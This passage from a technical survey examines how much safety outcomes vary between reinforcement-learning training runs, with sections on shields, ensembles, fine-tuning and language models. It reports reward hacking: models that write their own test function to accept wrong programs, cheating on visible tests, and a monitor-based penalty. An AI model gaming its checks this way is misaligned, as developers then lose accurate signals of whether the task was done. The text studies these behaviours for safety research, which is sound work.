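Shared draws are useful in the paired comparisons described earlier, if both methods use the same environments within each pair of runs and every pair gets a new draw. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the variance of the estimated difference for n pairs:

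Var(paired) = Var(independent) − (2/n) Cov(Y₁, Y₀)

where Y₁ and Y₀ are the two methods' results with the same seed. If the covariance is negative, pairing makes the estimate worse.

Sharma tested this in a simulated economy where a learning program sets taxes, with and without a universal basic income. Across 22 pairs of runs in which the program's goal combined output and equality, basic income lowered a standard index of wealth inequality by 0.039 (95% interval 0.027 to 0.052 with pairing). Analysing the same results as independent runs gave an interval that included zero. Pairing made the comparison more precise, but the learned policies still varied greatly from seed to seed.

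*Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) explains that for language-model agents, too, pairing changes how the environment draws relate to one another but not the probabilities of each draw. Pairing also requires a separate random-number generator for the environments because, as Patterson and colleagues point out, networks of different sizes use different amounts of random numbers.

### Making the learner more stable

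Some runs fail because of what happens inside the network. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) trained policies to control simulated bodies from camera images, with 40 seeds on each of five tasks. On some tasks, most of the variation came from a few runs that stopped improving early and never recovered.

Pairs of runs with the same initial weights and the same first experience had almost uncorrelated results, so unlucky initial weights weren't the main cause of the differences between runs. In failed runs on a walking task, the network's outputs had become so large that the actions stayed near their limits. Small changes to the weights then barely affected the actions, so the policy had almost nothing to learn from.

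Bjorck and colleagues prevented this by scaling the values in the network's second-to-last layer to a fixed overall size. Together with other changes, this reduced the standard deviation by an average factor of more than three across 21 tasks and raised the average reward. The results may not extend to safety, because a robot that never learns to walk may never break a speed limit.

In their study of adaptive curricula, Obando-Ceron and colleagues left the curriculum rules alone and changed only the part of the network that predicts future reward:

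- *Weight clipping* keeps every weight within a fixed range. If an update moves a weight outside it, the algorithm sets the weight to the nearest limit.
- *Categorical value prediction* replaces a single predicted number with probabilities for 51 intervals of possible values. This limits how strongly one very wrong prediction can change the network.

Each method was trained with five seeds for two billion steps on physics puzzles of three levels of complexity. Policies trained with both changes solved more hand-designed puzzles not used in training, and earned higher returns at all three levels. On the most complex puzzles, clipping alone did about as well as both changes. When training on the simplest puzzles continued to five billion steps, the ordinary learner's return fell while the stabilised learner's kept rising.

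The changes also helped when environments came from a fixed distribution, so at least some of the benefit doesn't depend on the feedback between policy and curriculum. The study reports interquartile means with confidence intervals, but no figures for the spread between runs. It therefore shows higher task success and return, but not that the runs became safer or more alike.

Steadying the penalty weight in constrained algorithms should similarly reduce differences that arise only because training stopped when the cost was temporarily high or low.

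### Blocking unsafe actions

A *shield* is a program that stops a policy from taking actions judged unsafe. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes pre-shields, which remove unsafe actions before the policy chooses, from post-shields, which replace an unsafe choice with a safe one.

When outcomes depend on chance, their shield calculates v(s, a), the highest achievable probability of staying safe for the next h steps after taking action a in state s. It blocks the action if

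v(s, a) < λ × max v(s, b)

where the maximum is over all available actions b, and λ is a threshold between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9 and a best action that is 98% safe, the shield blocks every action that is less than about 88% safe. If the best action is only 50% safe, it allows actions down to 45%. A shield can't rescue a robot that is already in a situation where every action is dangerous.

To calculate these probabilities, the shield needs a complete and accurate model of everything in the environment that affects safety, but Tappler and colleagues note that such a model is rarely available. Their method therefore learns one from the policy's own episodes and repeatedly builds a new shield from it. The first shield allows every action, so it can't prevent early accidents. Learned shields can also differ between runs, because if the policy never encounters ice in a run, there is no data from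 which to model it.

Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, tested another shield that improves with data. They used a version of the task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, with limits on the car's position and speed. They trained a deep Q-network and the simpler SARSA algorithm with 30 seeds each. A run counted as fully safe if none of its 4,000 training steps was unsafe.

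| Learner | Fully safe without shield | Fully safe with shield | Reached the goal without shield | Reached the goal with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| SARSA | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The shield made every run fully safe with both learners, which improved the average and removed the differences in safety. Fewer SARSA runs reached the goal with the shield, perhaps because the car has to build up speed and the shield restricts actions near the limits. But with 30 runs each, chance could explain the changes in how often both learners reached the goal.

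This shield doesn't need the car's exact equations of motion, but the developer must specify the safe region and supply a smaller starting set of safe states, with actions that very probably keep the car inside it. The method also needs a finite list of actions and a suitable mathematical description of states and actions for estimating the probabilities of what happens next. For the car, it checks a grid of 200 positions by 30 speeds. A robot with ten state variables, even with only 30 values for each, would need about 590 trillion grid points.

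The experiment measures safety during training with the shield on, so it doesn't show that the policies would be safe without it. A policy that a shield has always protected may have learned little about dangerous actions, so removing the shield after training could reveal large differences between runs.

### Combining several policies

An *ensemble* combines policies from several runs by averaging their choices or taking a majority vote, so one policy's mistake has less effect. Kenton and colleagues found that ensembles of nine networks reduced catastrophes in gridworlds, but ensembles of five policies helped little in CoinRun.

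Averaging helps least when the policies share a weakness. Suppose each policy in the ice example trains on its own 50 environments, and they choose each action by majority vote. The chance that most of them never encountered ice in training is 26% with five policies and 20% with nine, compared with 36% for a single policy. If they all train on the same 50 environments, the chance stays at 36% however many policies vote.

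### What do these remedies cost?

Most of these remedies require more computing. The robot-arm experiment used eight graphics processors for five days of training. An ensemble of five requires five training runs, and then five network calculations for every decision. Hashimoto and colleagues' method for certifying a learned shield requires fresh data that the learner may not use for training. This leaves less computing for the extra runs needed to show whether a remedy works.

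A safety measure can also make runs differ more. On the hard driving level, *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) found that typical returns were similar with and without a safety signal from an image model, but returns varied more between seeds with the signal because a few runs failed catastrophically.

Methods that reduce violations may also make policies too cautious. In Kenton and colleagues' gridworlds, blocking actions that a classifier labelled dangerous reduced catastrophes, but policies using the classifier solved fewer levels when trained on more than 100 environments. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) rewarded policies for varying their actions and penalised failures, which led the policies to avoid situations with few safe actions.

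A one-legged robot trained with a larger bonus for varied actions fell less often when the researchers disturbed its movements, but it also moved more slowly. At high settings of the bonus, some policies hopped forward as intended and others stood still.

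## Do language models show the same differences between runs?

A language model starts as a *pretrained* network, which has learned from a very large collection of writing how to continue text. Reinforcement learning then treats this network as a policy. The state is the text so far, each action adds a word or part of a word, and an episode is usually one complete answer.

A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each one, for example by running tests on a program the model has written. It then makes each answer more or less likely according to

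a = (r − m)/s

where r is the answer's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If all the answers score the same, the model learns nothing from them.

Prompts serve as the training environments for language models, and the seed usually determines their order. It also determines which answers the model samples and the starting values of any *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that are trained while the original network stays fixed. The pretrained weights are normally the same in every run, which removes one source of variation.

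Chance in which answers are sampled can make runs differ. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance per answer of trying a trick that fools the tests, and that it samples 256 answers per training step. After 200 steps, about 60% of runs will never have tried the trick. If the trick occurs in a group of 16 answers and the other 15 fail, its reward is 3.9 standard deviations above the group's mean. If eight of the others had solved the problem honestly, its reward would be only 0.9 standard deviations above the mean. A single successful trick on a hard problem can therefore change the model considerably.

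### When does reward hacking begin?

*Reward hacking* means earning reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied when it becomes common during reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3 models, which have downloadable weights, on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. The model is told that a function called run_tests() will check its solution but isn't shown the function, so it can write its own version that accepts wrong programs and still collect the full reward. They define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks.

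They trained ten runs for each of eight configurations of a model with 4 billion parameters. All ten runs of a configuration used the same prompt order, so prompt order can't explain the differences among them. To see how well five runs represent a configuration, they repeatedly split the ten at random into two groups of five. The median onset in one group differed from the median in the other by 23.5% on average.

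The average gap was between 9% and 45% for seven of the configurations. For the eighth, which had a lower learning rate, it was exactly zero, probably because almost none of its runs reached the onset and the analysis assigns the last training step to any run that doesn't.

If runs start hacking at different times, stopping them all at the same step can leave some less safe than others. Suppose the step at which a run begins hacking in most answers follows a normal distribution with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 50. If the developer stops every run at step 150, 16% of them will already be hacking in most answers, while the others may look much safer.

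Changing the prompt order can also shift when hacking begins. Deng and colleagues found that putting easy problems first led to earlier hacking than many other orders. They suggest this is because hard problems then come late in training, and correct solutions to them are rare and compete less with hacks. This fits the GRPO calculation above, in which a hack gains most when the other answers fail. Deng and colleagues also used a simulator to select four hand-designed orders of the same problems. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average under these orders than under one random order and three simple sorting rules.

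But a seed normally produces a random shuffle, which mixes easy and hard problems fairly evenly. Two shuffles probably differ much less in their effect than two orders designed to be different. Two of the eight configurations differ only in their random order, but two orders are too few to estimate how much variation shuffling adds. A crossed design with many random orders and several runs for each would provide that estimate.

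### Runs that cheat and runs that don't

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that reinforcement-learning runs with the same settings can produce very different results. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to solve programming problems. Without a penalty for cheating, 82% to 91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats, depending on the settings.

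They also trained the model with a penalty for cheating, which made the reward R − λψ. Here R is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, ψ is a monitor's score from 0 to 1 for cheating, and λ is the weight of the penalty. If λ is 1, a successful cheat earns 0, the same as an honest failure, when the monitor is certain it is a cheat, and more than 0 when the monitor is less certain.

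With this weight, they compared two monitors using 16 runs each. Cheating made up 29.8% of passing solutions under one monitor and 38.8% under the other. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 36.3 points in favour of the first monitor to 17.6 points in favour of the second. An interval that wide from 16 pairs of runs implies that the differences within pairs had a standard deviation of about 55 points. The standard deviation would have been about 67 points if every run had cheated either always or never, so many runs must have cheated almost always or almost never.

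Raising the penalty to λ = 10 reduced cheating to below 5% under both monitors. It also reduced the variation between runs, to a standard deviation of about 9 points, estimated from the interval.

Cheating was so common partly because of instructions in the prompts to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", along with a statement that recognising the example inputs would count as success. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much runs can differ than of how often models cheat unprompted. Each run also had only 120 training steps, with one of 200 problems per step, so it missed at least 80 problems. Some of the variation between runs could have come from differences in which problems they included.

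### Can test scores be more stable?

Two studies of reinforcement learning give very different figures for how much overall test scores vary between runs. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. By the power formula explained earlier, detecting a true gain of 5 points would then take about 16 runs per method, while 3 points would take about 44 and 2 points about 99.

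In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve programming problems, using three seeds for each of three reward rules. The share of problems solved had a standard deviation below 0.5 points for a model with 32 billion parameters and about 0.7 to 1.0 points for one with 7 billion. The number of runs needed is proportional to the variance, so a standard deviation ten times smaller reduces that number about a hundredfold.

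Neither figure is precise, and some of the variation in the guide may come from testing. An appendix gives results for several models on 30 competition mathematics questions, repeated with four seeds. Two models that had received no reinforcement learning had standard deviations of 4.1 and 3.2 points, and differences in that training can't have caused this variation. A trained model with 32 billion parameters had a standard deviation of 2.9 points in one number format and 8.5 in another.

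Three runs can easily make a method look more stable than it is. If results follow a normal distribution, a measured standard deviation of 0.5 points from three runs is compatible with a true value between about 0.3 and 3. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter models also come from different families, so comparing them doesn't establish that larger models vary less.

Runs with similar overall scores can differ more in how they fail. On the hard problems, the 32-billion-parameter runs trained with all the tests gave wrong answers or crashed in 49.0% of cases (standard deviation 3.3 points) and exceeded the time or memory limits in another 8.7% (standard deviation 0.9 points). The hard problems are only part of the evaluation, so sampling error may account for some of the extra variation, but a developer who cares about a particular kind of failure should measure its spread directly.

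### Do runs differ when the model only imitates examples?

In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to reproduce example answers from a fixed dataset. As in offline reinforcement learning, the model doesn't collect new data from its own behaviour, but training runs can still differ in safety.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two models on two collections of ordinary questions and answers, with safety-related questions removed. They trained each model on each collection five times, changing only the seed, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They then gave each checkpoint 440 unsafe requests and measured how many it fulfilled.

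A model with about 1 billion parameters fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. This was the widest gap among 20 combinations of model, data and training length, so the typical difference is smaller. Random sampling of the answers can add to the variation. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, whatever the seed.

Fine-tuning damaged the small model's safety much less when Fraser and colleagues replaced the human-written answers in the training data with answers the model had generated itself.

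In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used supervised training to teach a model to reason in Greek. They ran the training three times with the same data and settings, and measured several kinds of behaviour in each run. The seed changed only the starting values of the adapter and the order of the data.

| Seed | Average test score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line | Median Greek share of the reasoning |
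|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 56.2% | 10% | 100% |
| 43 | 68.7% | 35.6% | 41% | 100% |
| 44 | 76.4% | 54.0% | 3% | 100% |

The second run did much worse at logic and at following the requested format. Random sampling of answers can't explain the differences between runs, because the model always chose its most likely next word during testing. All three runs still reasoned in Greek, perhaps because the examples showed the model directly which language to reason in.

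An experimenter who checked only the language of reasoning would have concluded that the seed hardly mattered. Similarly, runs could refuse one kind of unsafe request equally often but differ in how often they refuse another. The computer-use agent described earlier, whose training mostly combined imitation with a reward, also varied far more on some tasks than on others.

### Training runs that happen only once

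These experiments were possible because the models or the training runs were fairly small. Fraser and colleagues note that high computing costs usually limit fine-tuning experiments to a single run with fixed settings. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 runs per method to confirm their largest apparent improvement and about 40 to confirm a smaller one. They could not do that many in either case.

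The computing time needed rises quickly with model size. Each of Zheng and colleagues' reasoning runs at 32 billion parameters used 256 graphics processors for about 44 hours, or about 11,000 processor-hours. If such runs had a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 2-point gain would take 198 runs, or about 2.2 million processor-hours. The largest models take far more computing time to train, and developers generally complete the full training process only once per model.

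A developer who trains a model only once can't tell how much safety varies between runs. If a successor is safer, even thorough testing can't show whether a new method or luck caused the improvement.

Starting every run from the same weights can also hide variation. For one experiment, Zheng and colleagues taught the model to use programming tools through two rounds of reinforcement learning and two of supervised fine-tuning. They ran each stage once and started all later runs from the resulting model, so any lucky or unlucky outcome in the preparation would affect those runs alike. In the two-stage experiment with a pole on a cart, most of the differences seemed to arise in the first stage, so repeating only the second would have missed them.

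### What can smaller repeated runs stand in for?

The best evidence that small runs can predict larger ones comes from SimHack. Deng and colleagues fitted their simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict when hacking would begin in a 4-billion-parameter model. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, less than half the error from using five real runs of the larger model. It also ranked the eight configurations more accurately than those five runs did, with a correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67. The ten small runs took about 133 processor-hours, while one run of the larger model took about 49.

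The simulator was less helpful for predicting unlucky runs. Its error for the 20th percentile of onsets, the point by which the earliest fifth of runs had started hacking, was 0.079, compared with 0.083 for five real runs. The small and large models also came from the same family and trained on the same problems with the same loophole. The simulator needed many sampled answers from the larger model to estimate how often that model hacked before training. Predictions for a model hundreds of times larger, or for a loophole nobody has noticed, would be much less certain.

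Small models may also be unable to discover a trick that a larger model might discover in only some runs. Every small run would then look honest, and the measured variance would be zero. So although repeated small runs can reveal that a training method is unstable, agreement among them is only weak evidence that large runs would agree too.

Checkpoints from a single large run cannot replace separate runs. Verma points out that variation between checkpoints and uncertainty from a limited test set measure different things, and that neither can be used in the power formula.

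A developer who can't repeat a whole large run could rerun its final stage several times from the same saved copy, with new seeds and prompt orders. This would test the full-size model and show how much its safety varies because of chance in that stage, but it would miss any differences that could arise earlier.
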